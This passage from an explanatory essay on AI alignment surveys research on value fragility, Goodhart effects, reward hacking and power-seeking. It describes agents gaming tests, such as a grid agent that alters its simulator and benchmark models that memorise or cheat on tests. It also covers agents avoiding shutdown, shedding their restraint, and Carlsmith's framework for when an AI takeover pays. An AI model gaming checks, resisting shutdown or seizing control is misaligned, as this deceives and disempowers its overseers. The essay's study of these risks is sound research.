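Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model by comparing it with individual lives. They think that someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money but severe depression might have a level of well-being closer to a typical person's than to that of someone for whom everything is going well. That seems right, but it also suggests that a strict product gives one bad factor too much effect, since few people would say that a life with one very bad factor is worth almost nothing. Human values may well lie somewhere between a sum and a product. If so, a missing desire would do more damage than its share of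 the total but would rarely ruin everything on its own.

Their essay gives another reason to expect large losses, which does not depend on multiplying anything. On some ethical views, total value grows in proportion to the resources that go into it, so the best future is the most valuable arrangement of matter, repeated as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a few arrangements are probably far better than nearly all the rest, just as a few books sell far more than most. An agent with slightly wrong desires might pick a different arrangement and fill the universe with that. Views that put an upper limit on how much good is possible could be easier to satisfy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of them are demanding too.

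Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument also applies to human civilisations, including pleasant ones where nearly everyone gets what they want. If they are right, a human government with slightly mistaken values could also waste most of the future. Their argument supports the claim that small differences in values matter, but it weakens the assumption that the future would be close to ideal as long as humans stayed in charge.

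### The right desires in the wrong proportions

Adding what the goal leaves out may not fix it because, as Neth notes, a proxy can go wrong in other ways. It can include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, perhaps because nobody knows the right ones and the designers just add everything up. It can also track something that people do not care about but that usually accompanies something they do. The first theorem extends to this last case: if people want $x$ and the agent pursues $y$, the agent will still reduce $x$ to its minimum whenever that frees resources for $y$, even if the two used to rise together.

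One part of *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, considers an agent that cares about everything humans care about and wants more of each. It differs from humans only in the weights it uses to trade one thing off against another. For example, humans value $2a + b$ and the agent values $a + 2b$.

How much humans lose depends on the shape of the budget. Suppose first that $a$ and $b$ cannot be negative and that $a + b$ is at most 1. Each unit of $a$ given up allows one more unit of $b$, so the agent puts the whole budget into $b$. Humans get a utility of 1, half of the most they could have had, which was 2 with the whole budget in $a$.

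Now suppose that $a^2 + b^2$ is at most 1, so that each extra unit of $b$ costs more than the last. The agent's best choice is $a = 1/\sqrt5$ and $b = 2/\sqrt5$, and humans get

$$2a + b = \frac{2}{\sqrt5} + \frac{2}{\sqrt5} = \frac{4}{\sqrt5} \approx 1.79$$

Their own best choice would have given them $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. They keep 80 percent of that because diminishing returns stop the agent from abandoning $a$.

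The same calculation works for other weights. If humans value $ka + b$ and the agent values $a + kb$, with $k > 1$, humans keep a share of $1/k$ on the straight budget and $2k/(k^2+1)$ on the curved one.

| $k$ | Share humans keep if $a + b \le 1$ | Share humans keep if $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |

When the weights differ by only 10 percent, humans lose little on either budget, even though the agent optimises perfectly. But a slight difference can still be ruinous if humans value the product $a \times b$. An agent that values $a + 1.1b$ still spends the whole straight budget on $b$, so $a$ is zero and humans get nothing.

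A state is efficient if no possible change would raise one attribute without lowering another. An agent that wants more of every attribute will always head for efficient states. Cross and colleagues prove that, in worlds where the attributes have upper and lower limits, any efficient state could be the favourite of some such agent, including the one that humans like least. They imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighted these wrongly enough, it would serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction drop to nothing.

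The theorem is also mildly reassuring, since an agent that cares about every attribute will not waste resources that could have improved everything at once. In the two budgets above, the worst state for humans has none of either good, and no agent that valued both would choose it. Such an agent can bring about the worst possible state only if that state is also efficient, which Cross and colleagues admit is not very natural. Having desires in the wrong proportions can therefore be harmful, but it seems less dangerous than lacking one entirely.

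### Agents that pass a strict test

The calculations so far assume a known error in the agent's desires. Cross and colleagues also ask whether a test could catch dangerous errors before anyone switches the agent on. In their set-up, researchers train an agent until its values agree with human values to some guaranteed degree, then release it to optimise the world. They call the agent's values catastrophic if enough optimisation is certain to reduce the expected value for humans to the lowest possible level, whatever state the world starts in and however the agent optimises.

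The analysis begins with a world that has a fixed number of states, each of which humans rate from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the agent's ratings differ from human ratings in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If humans rate no state as perfect, an agent with catastrophic values can satisfy this guarantee exactly when $\beta$ is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which means the guarantee allows at least one wrong rating.

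The proof constructs the agent by copying all the human ratings, then changing the rating of the worst state to 1. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches.

| Setting of the switches | Human rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
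| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with humans about three of the four settings, including which of those three is best, but it chooses the fourth, which crashes the trains. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so a junction with 20 switches has over a million. A guarantee that the agent is wrong about at most one of them would not rule out an agent like this.

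If humans rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, an agent must make more errors to be catastrophic in this strict sense. It must misjudge every perfect state as well as the worst one, which takes 31 errors if 30 states out of 100 are perfect. People who would be delighted with many different futures are therefore safer than people who would be delighted with only one. But this result depends partly on the definition. An agent that gave its highest rating to both a perfect state and a train crash would not count as catastrophic, because it might choose the perfect state, though few people would want to rely on that.

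Cross and colleagues then consider worlds that vary continuously, such as a box containing a fixed number of atoms that could be anywhere inside it. Ratings now change smoothly from one state to the next. The training guarantees that if someone picks a state at random, the chance that the agent's rating is wrong by more than $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$. They prove that an agent with catastrophic values can always meet this guarantee, for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above zero. They add a very thin spike to the human ratings at the state humans like least, so that the agent rates that state above all others. If the spike is thin enough, random checks will almost never land on it.

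This is consistent with the bound in the previous section, which requires accurate ratings in every state. By that bound, an agent whose ratings are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it optimises. But even if the agent is wrong by more than 0.01 in fewer than one state in a billion, people can still lose everything. This is because the agent searches for the highest rating rather than picking states at random, and if there is a spike, the highest rating will be there.

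Researchers call this *extremal Goodhart*, the form of Goodhart's law in which a proxy works well in ordinary cases and fails at the extremes. Among the diets people usually eat, more vegetables tend to go with better health. But the diet with the most vegetables contains nothing else, and nobody stays healthy on it for long. This diet fails the same way the recommender does, because vegetables crowd out other food. A spike can cause failure without crowding anything out. The agent in the railway example rates a crash highly only because it has a false idea of what is good in one rare situation.

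An agent that shares some human desires may therefore agree with humans almost everywhere and still want something dreadful. More checks on ordinary cases would lower $\beta$ but never make it zero. Knowing a limit on how wrong the agent could be in the states it would seek out would be far more useful, but those are the states that people find hardest to examine in advance.

### From possible to likely

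Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic agents can exist, not that training is likely to produce them. This is a large gap in the case for pessimism. Their spike is contrived, and they expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned if the test were strict.

Estimating the risk requires knowing how often training produces each possible set of values. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that machine learning tends to find simple functions, which would favour human values alone over human values with a spike added, since the latter are presumably more complicated. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and they note that the choice of language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes. A spike can also arise by accident, because an error only has to lift one bad state above all the good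 ones, and a world with more possible states offers more opportunities for such an error.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show more than that such cases exist. They study goals that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, and whose goal is to have few outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages happen when sensors cross a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to protect itself. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

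Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an agent with two hypothetical robots. A robot with a randomly chosen way of behaving would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would do everything in its power to achieve it, and would probably make the world uninhabitable for people. An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

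They then ask how much an agent's goal must reflect about human preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold. Their answer is a lower bound:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p} \times D$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that the goal contains about what the designers really want. $D$ is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be achievable. The designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the goal has to work as a contingency plan. If only one outcome in a billion will be achievable, the plan needs about a billion safe outcomes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and conclude that the total would be prohibitive.

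Unlike the result about spikes, this one covers every goal that contains too little information, including goals that nobody contrived to be bad. But it makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows exactly how its environment works and finds the best possible plan, and that what the designers want is statistically independent of what is achievable. The most important assumption is that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is.

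Marklund and colleagues call this last assumption a limitation. They relax it by sorting outcomes into groups. All the outcomes in a group are equally good, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. They argue that the bound would remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. But people generalise far more widely than this, and so do AI systems that learn from human writing. A reader who learns from one novel that people hate being imprisoned does not have to learn it again for every other prison. If a system generalises this way, a modest amount of information about human preferences could cover a vast number of outcomes.

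The size of the bound also depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Marklund and colleagues explain their result with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that one in a billion is achievable, and that the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. $D$ is then about 4 bits, and the goal must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is less than the text from which large language models learn, although only part of that text is about what people want. Describing one outcome completely may take terabytes, but specifying some safe outcome takes few bits if safe outcomes are common. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all the outcomes a powerful agent could choose, which is close to the conclusion that the argument about fragile values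 was meant to support.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a goal containing very little information can still do some good if the agent optimises it only gently. In their model, an agent that understands little of what people want becomes dangerous because it is extremely good at achieving its own goal.

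## Why greater capability makes a small difference in desires matter more

Suppose an agent wants only for people to be happy. While it has little power, it may look like an agent that also values their freedom. People who choose their own work and friends tend to be happier than people who have no choice, so the agent can make people a little happier by giving them a little more freedom. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are illustrative.

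| Option | Happiness | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Open a free counselling service | 6 | 5 |
| Let people choose their own working hours | 7 | 7 |
| Put a pleasant sedative in the water supply | 8 | 2 |
| Wire every brain for permanent bliss | 10 | 0 |

If only the first three options are available, the first agent lets people choose their working hours. So does a second agent, which cares about both happiness and freedom and adds the two scores together. Once the agents can put the sedative in the water supply, the first agent switches to that. The second still lets people choose their hours, because that option has a total score of 14 and the sedative has 10. When brain surgery on that scale becomes possible, the first agent switches again. Its desires stay the same throughout, but it wants freedom only as a means to happiness, so it gives up that means when more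 power provides a better one.

People themselves can stop being useful to an agent in the same way. A weak agent that wants a hospital built needs builders, so it has to pay them and keep them safe whether or not it cares about them. Once it has machines that build faster, it will look after the builders only if it cares about them.

Greater capability also creates options that are better for everyone. A cure for depression might score 9 for happiness and leave people entirely free. But the first agent will choose the cure only if no other option scores higher for happiness, and each new ability gives it more options to compare.

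### Searching harder

A capable agent can reach more outcomes, and it is also better at finding the ones it prefers. Cross and colleagues represent this second ability by a number $k$, the agent's optimising power. In one of their examples, the chance that the world ends up in state $x$ is

$$\Omega_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the chance of that state if the agent does nothing, and $g(x)$ is the agent's rating of it. When $k$ is 0, the agent has no effect. As $k$ rises, the states it rates highly become more likely and the rest become less likely.

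We can apply this to the railway junction example, where the agent agrees with humans about three settings of the switches but gives its top rating to the fourth, which causes a crash. Suppose that at first the crash setting has a 1 percent chance of occurring and each of the others has a 33 percent chance.

| Optimising power $k$ | Chance of a crash | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
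| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

At first the agent improves the average outcome, because it mostly moves the trains from bad settings to good ones. Someone who watched only the average would be pleased with the change from 0 to 10, even though crashes had become nearly seven times as likely.

### How much power is enough

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states that for people to flourish, they must be part of the agent's "most preferred reachable outcome". This condition applies even if the agent can't get exactly what it wants. Perhaps no agent ever will, because it would have to know which outcome it likes best, find a plan that leads there, have the technology to carry out the plan, and stop anyone from undoing the result. But an agent with modest powers still prefers one of the outcomes it can reach, and that outcome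 may be a bad one.

In the happiness example, putting a sedative in the water takes some chemistry and access to the waterworks, far less than performing brain surgery on everyone would take. An agent can do serious harm if just one harmful option is within reach and it prefers that option to all the good ones. Harm is also more likely if nobody checks the agent's work closely. Software companies already face this problem, as Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues point out in a 2026 study of coding agents, AI systems that write programs with little supervision. The agents produce more code than any developer can review, so developers rely on automated tests, and the agents can aim to pass the tests instead of writing good programs.

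The difference between modest and extreme power still matters, because people can often reverse the harm a modestly powerful agent does. They could notice the sedative and clean the water. The argument for a lasting catastrophe holds only if the agent can also stop them from doing this.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known measurements of how optimisation first helps and then hurts come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied a common way of training chatbots. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, as a proxy for what people want. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

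Gao and colleagues needed far more human judgements than they could afford to see when the proxy fails, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human judges. This "gold" model produced 100,000 comparisons between answers, which they used to train proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked how the gold model scored the results.

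They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model itself changes, as training strengthens whatever earns a high score. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its original behaviour by a distance $d$, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. The gold score $R$ followed these curves:

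$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score falls more slowly after its peak and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ curve after trying up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000.

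Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, gave better gold scores. This is encouraging because it means a more accurate goal can withstand more optimisation.

When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not over-optimise more. It started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. So the damage came from optimising harder, and a model's size did not by itself make it optimise harder. However, they tested only two sizes and thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

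### When errors have heavy tails

Whether over-optimisation ends badly depends partly on how large the proxy's rare errors can be, according to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error.

A quantity has a *light tail* if extreme values are extremely rare, as with human height, and a *heavy tail* if they are much less rare, as with wealth. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. If they have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other probably has ordinary wealth.

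The same reasoning applies to the two parts of a proxy score, the true value $V$ and the error $X$. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent, average zero, and follow the same bell curve. An answer with a score of 10 will have a true value of about 5 on average, and one with a score of 20 a true value of about 10. These scores are higher than the true values on average, but choosing higher scores still leads to better answers. If the errors have a heavy tail and true value does not, an enormous score is almost certainly due to an enormous error, and the answer is on average no better than an ordinary one.

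Developers often try to limit such errors by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the errors have heavy tails. A model could behave normally nearly all the time but very occasionally give an answer that receives an extremely high score. If one answer in a million scored 100 million, the average score would rise by 100. The penalty would be tiny because the model has hardly changed, and the higher average would bring users nothing of value.

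Kwa and colleagues call optimisation "catastrophic" when it achieves no more than leaving the model alone. This is a milder meaning than the word has in the argument about shared desires. People end up worse off than before only if high error also comes at the expense of something they value, as in the theorems on incomplete goals.

They tested two publicly available reward models for heavy tails. They scored tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot answers, then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed. If a chatbot used the best string they found in 1 percent of its answers, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, while its behaviour would move far from the original. But there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, far too many to search, so they could not rule out rare strings with huge scores.

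Light tails guarantee improvement only if error and true value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. In their example, the proxy judges good and bad answers perfectly but makes mistakes about mediocre ones. If the mistakes are large enough, nearly all the top scores go to mediocre answers, even though the errors have a light tail. The researchers think this kind of dependence probably explains why the gold scores fell in the OpenAI experiments.

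These results make the effect of capability less certain than the happiness example suggests. A better search can keep helping people if the agent's errors about human values are small or unrelated to how good an outcome is, but it will find outcomes that people would hate if the errors are concentrated in those outcomes.

### Do stronger models exploit flaws more?

An AI is *reward hacking* when it raises a measured score by exploiting flaws in the measurement. A stronger model might do this less because it can earn the score honestly more often, or it might do it more because it is better at spotting flaws. There is recent evidence for both.

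*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. One agent was supposed to write a compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line program that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

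For every tenfold increase in program size, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points, although size only roughly predicted the gap in any one run. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

Some of the gap may be honest failure, though Zhao and colleagues treat all of it as reward hacking. An agent that tries to write a good database but gets the design wrong could also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The smaller gap for stronger models may therefore show that they are better programmers, not that they are less willing to cheat.

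*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, which performed best on the original versions of the tasks, cheated 54 percent of the time on one set of the impossible versions. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so more capable models do not always cheat more.

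The two studies are compatible because a stronger model has less need to cheat when honest work would earn the score, but can cheat more effectively when honest work would not. The second situation is closer to the argument about shared desires, in which the agent most wants an outcome that people do not want.

The effect of model size alone is unclear. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less reward hacking in larger models, but 11.9 percent remained in a model with 32 billion parameters under the most favourable conditions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite in one coding environment, where visible reward hacking appeared only once models were large enough.

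Training may matter more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 percent. The survey calls this suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale, because the studies use such different tasks and methods.

Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), claims that the risks "scale directly with model capabilities". This goes beyond the evidence if it means how often models cheat, but it is more convincing if it means how much harm each exploit can do. A chatbot that games its score gives someone a poor answer, while an agent that does so when running part of a company can misdirect its money and decisions.

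### Agents that stop short of extremes

Carlsmith questions whether a powerful agent must always pursue its favourite outcome, as this section has assumed so far. On the usual account, any very intelligent agent that has desires will optimise for them to an extreme. He suspects that this leaves something out, and that agents might differ in how strongly their desires drive them as well as in how capable they are. Many clever people, for example, want money without organising their whole lives around getting as much of it as possible.

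Restraint would help most with an agent that already shares most human desires, such as Carlsmith's AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness. It would help less with a paperclip maker, which produces little that people value even when it pursues paperclips with restraint.

Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs that limit optimisation, and mention the *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the available actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, rather than always taking the best.

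Suppose an agent is choosing among a million plans of the kind people might ordinarily come up with. Ten of them would be disastrous, but a flaw in the agent's goal makes it rank those ten above all the others. An agent that always takes the top plan is then certain to cause a disaster. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of plans, is much less likely to cause one, provided that $q$ is not too small.

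| $q$ | Plans it picks from | Chance of disaster | Plans that its average choice beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 99.95% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 100% | nearly all |

With $q$ at 1 percent, the agent's chosen plan ranks above 99.5 percent of the others on average, and the risk is one in a thousand. In general, a quantiliser makes any plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as a random pick would. To use this limit, people need to know that disastrous plans are rare, but they don't need to know which plans are disastrous.

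The risk adds up, so an agent that made a thousand separate choices like this one would have about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one disaster. Disasters also might not be rare at all if the agent drew its list of plans from everything a superintelligence could do, instead of from what people ordinarily do. If the goal's errors have heavy tails, the plans at the top of the ranking may be there mostly because of those errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that in that case, even an agent that picks at random from all the options above a very high score may do no better than one that ignores its goal.

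Competition could erode this restraint. Each row of the table offers a better-ranked plan than the row above it, but with at least ten times the risk. A company whose rival uses a smaller $q$ would be tempted to lower its own. The temptation would be weak if the best plans were only slightly better than the rest, because a company would lose little by being careful. But in finance, where a few decisions can account for most of the profit, caution could be expensive.

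An agent that can modify itself might also remove the restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even if a young AI somehow acquired a preference for free people getting what they want, it would probably lose that preference once it began to reflect on and change itself. Their claim is about a preference, but the worry also applies to a rule that restrains an agent, since the agent would get more of what it wants without the rule.

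The worry is weaker if the restraint governs every choice the agent makes, including whether to modify itself. A quantiliser would remove its own restraint only if it happened to pick a plan that did so, and it probably would not if such plans are rare among those that people ordinarily make. But people at AI companies regularly plan to build more powerful systems, so a quantiliser that drew its plans from theirs might well build a successor without the restraint.

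## How humans lose their part in decisions

In step 3 of the argument, people at some point lose the power to overrule the agent. The agent might take control because people are obstructing its plans, or because it thinks they are running their own lives badly. Control could also pass to machines that never tried to take it, if people kept delegating decisions until they no longer made any important ones themselves.

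### Why many goals favour taking control

An agent could have a motive to take over because people might switch it off or give it a different goal, and either would make its current goal harder to achieve. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

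Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something similar in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad sets out and then criticises. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state carries a reward, and later rewards count for less. The power of a state is roughly how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

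$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for state $s$, $V^*_R$ is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

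Turner and colleagues prove that, for "most" reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, and that actions leading to more options tend to be optimal if the agent can't reach the same places another way. To illustrate "most," suppose a patient robot can either switch itself off for good or settle in one of three rooms. The four outcomes have four different rewards, which can be shuffled among them in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of the shuffles and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so three quarters of the possible robots avoid shutdown.

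The result depends on assuming that the robot always finds the best course of action, that being switched off is a single state it cannot leave, and that every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally, even those that training is unlikely to produce.

Thorstad attacks the last two with an example he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three quarters of the shuffles. Either designers have found an easy way to make most agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are much the same and ignore their number. But if the number of states doesn't matter, it can't be a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

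He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling rewards. If a man would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, we can swap those two values mathematically, but that doesn't show he nearly became a robber, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either, though people dispute how well it steers them.

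These objections weaken the theorems more than the informal argument. An agent that wants to run a hospital well has a reason to stay switched on, and that reason doesn't depend on counting states. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also tend to gather resources at others' expense. The value of keeping options open could even give an agent a reason not to disempower humans. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering them might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with.

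### When a takeover pays

An AI that has a reason to take control may have stronger reasons not to. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) relied on instrumental convergence. In May 2022 he raised his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 to more than 10 percent. He later decided that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he compares what an AI would gain and risk by attempting a takeover with its best peaceful alternative.

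Carlsmith doesn't write out a formula, but most of his factors fit a simple one. Let $S$ be the value to the agent of a successful takeover, $F$ the value of a failed one, $H$ the value it expects if humans stay in control, and $p$ its chance of success. If $S$ is greater than $F$, an attempt pays when

$$pS + (1-p)F > H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{H-F}{S-F}$$

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the condition is $p > H$. The chance of success must be above 99 percent for an agent that expects to get 99 percent of what it wants under human control, but only above 20 percent for one that expects to get 20 percent.

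*Inhibition* is Carlsmith's term for the agent's dislike of what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or killing. This dislike lowers the value of success. The table uses a scale on which an ordinary success is worth 100.

| Agent | Success | Human control | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 100 | 99 | 0 | over 99% |
| Discontented | 100 | 20 | 0 | over 20% |
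| Discontented and afraid of failing | 100 | 20 | −300 | over 80% |
| Discontented, with strong inhibitions | 40 | 20 | 0 | over 50% |
| Discontented, with very strong inhibitions | 15 | 20 | 0 | never worth it |

Companies already protect themselves in several of these ways at once. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her firm's payment system, with about an even chance of getting away with it. She may refrain because she likes her job, fears prison, doesn't want to live on the run, or thinks stealing is wrong. Her employer therefore doesn't need her to be perfectly moral or its payment system to be unbreakable.

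Greater capability raises $p$. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of success gains from a takeover even if it is already 99 percent satisfied. Its inhibitions also become less reliable, because an agent with many routes to power can look for one that its inhibitions don't cover. An agent that hates lying, for example, might mislead people using only true statements. Carlsmith's framework shows that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. For a weaker agent, the outcome depends on all the numbers in the table, and nobody yet knows how to measure them.

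### Agents that are easy to satisfy

The desires an agent shares with humans affect $H$, because a human-run world will contain plenty of what both want. But value fragility applies to the agent as well as to humans. If humans fill the future with what they like best, an agent with slightly different values may find that future almost worthless, and then even a small chance of successfully taking control could tempt it.

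Whether an agent would gain from attempting a takeover depends heavily on how quickly its desires are satisfied as it gets more resources. Imagine two agents that would each receive 1 percent of the world's resources under human control and all of them after a takeover. One values every unit of resources equally, so $H$ is 0.01 and an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than 1 percent. The other gets 95 percent of what it wants from its first 1 percent of resources, so $H$ is 0.95 and it needs a better than 95 percent chance. People could also raise $H$ by promising AIs some of what they want, if the AIs had reason to trust the promise.

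Bostrom describes an agent that wants at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the agent is already 99.9 percent sure, a successful takeover would make it 99.9999 percent sure, and it would lose the paperclip if the attempt failed. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99.9 percent, so, as Carlsmith observes, even a 1 percent risk of losing the paperclip makes the plan look unattractive. A takeover might also conflict with the agent's other desires. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family, but conquering the world would take them away from home for a month.

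Short horizons help for a similar reason. An agent that cares only about finishing a program in the next ten minutes has no use for power that takes a year to acquire. But this is reassuring only if all of the agent's desires are modest or short-term. If 30 percent of what it cares about is an unlimited desire for more computing, it might be only about 70 percent satisfied under human control, even if all its other desires are easily met.

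### Why would a slightly misaligned agent disempower everyone?

It is doubtful that a successful takeover would be the best outcome for an agent that shares many human desires, because success includes having disempowered humanity. The argument so far has assumed that it would be, apart from any unpleasantness on the way. If the agent dislikes human disempowerment enough, $S$ is lower than $H$, and no probability of success, however high, makes the attempt worthwhile.

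Thorstad's main objection is that agents won't necessarily pursue power whatever the harm to others, even though power would help with many goals. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have no obvious reason to enslave them.

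He thinks a takeover would require an agent with one of two much larger faults. One, which he calls *catastrophic underweighting*, is giving far too little importance to some kinds of human disempowerment. The other, *rapid swamping*, is caring about disempowerment but wanting something else so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs the harm. For instance, an agent might count humanity's loss of control as minus a million points and each star it gets to use as plus one. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so the harm to humanity would hardly affect the total.

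Thorstad doubts that training will produce faults this large. Researchers have seen simple agents learn the wrong goal. One collected keys when it was supposed to open chests. But he thinks a system that has learned from most of human knowledge is less likely to make such a mistake. He told OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understands what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would want.

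His objection is more successful against the idea that any missing desire would be enough to cause a catastrophe. A mind with every human value except a liking for novelty would presumably hate to tyrannise people, so it would need some further reason to seize power. The danger is greater if the agent lacks the desire for people to run their own affairs, or if one of its desires has no limit. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AIs with many strange preferences, and the more of these an AI has, the more likely it is that one is unlimited. But this is a prediction about training, and it doesn't follow merely from an agent's desires being incomplete.

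### What a powerful agent would need from people

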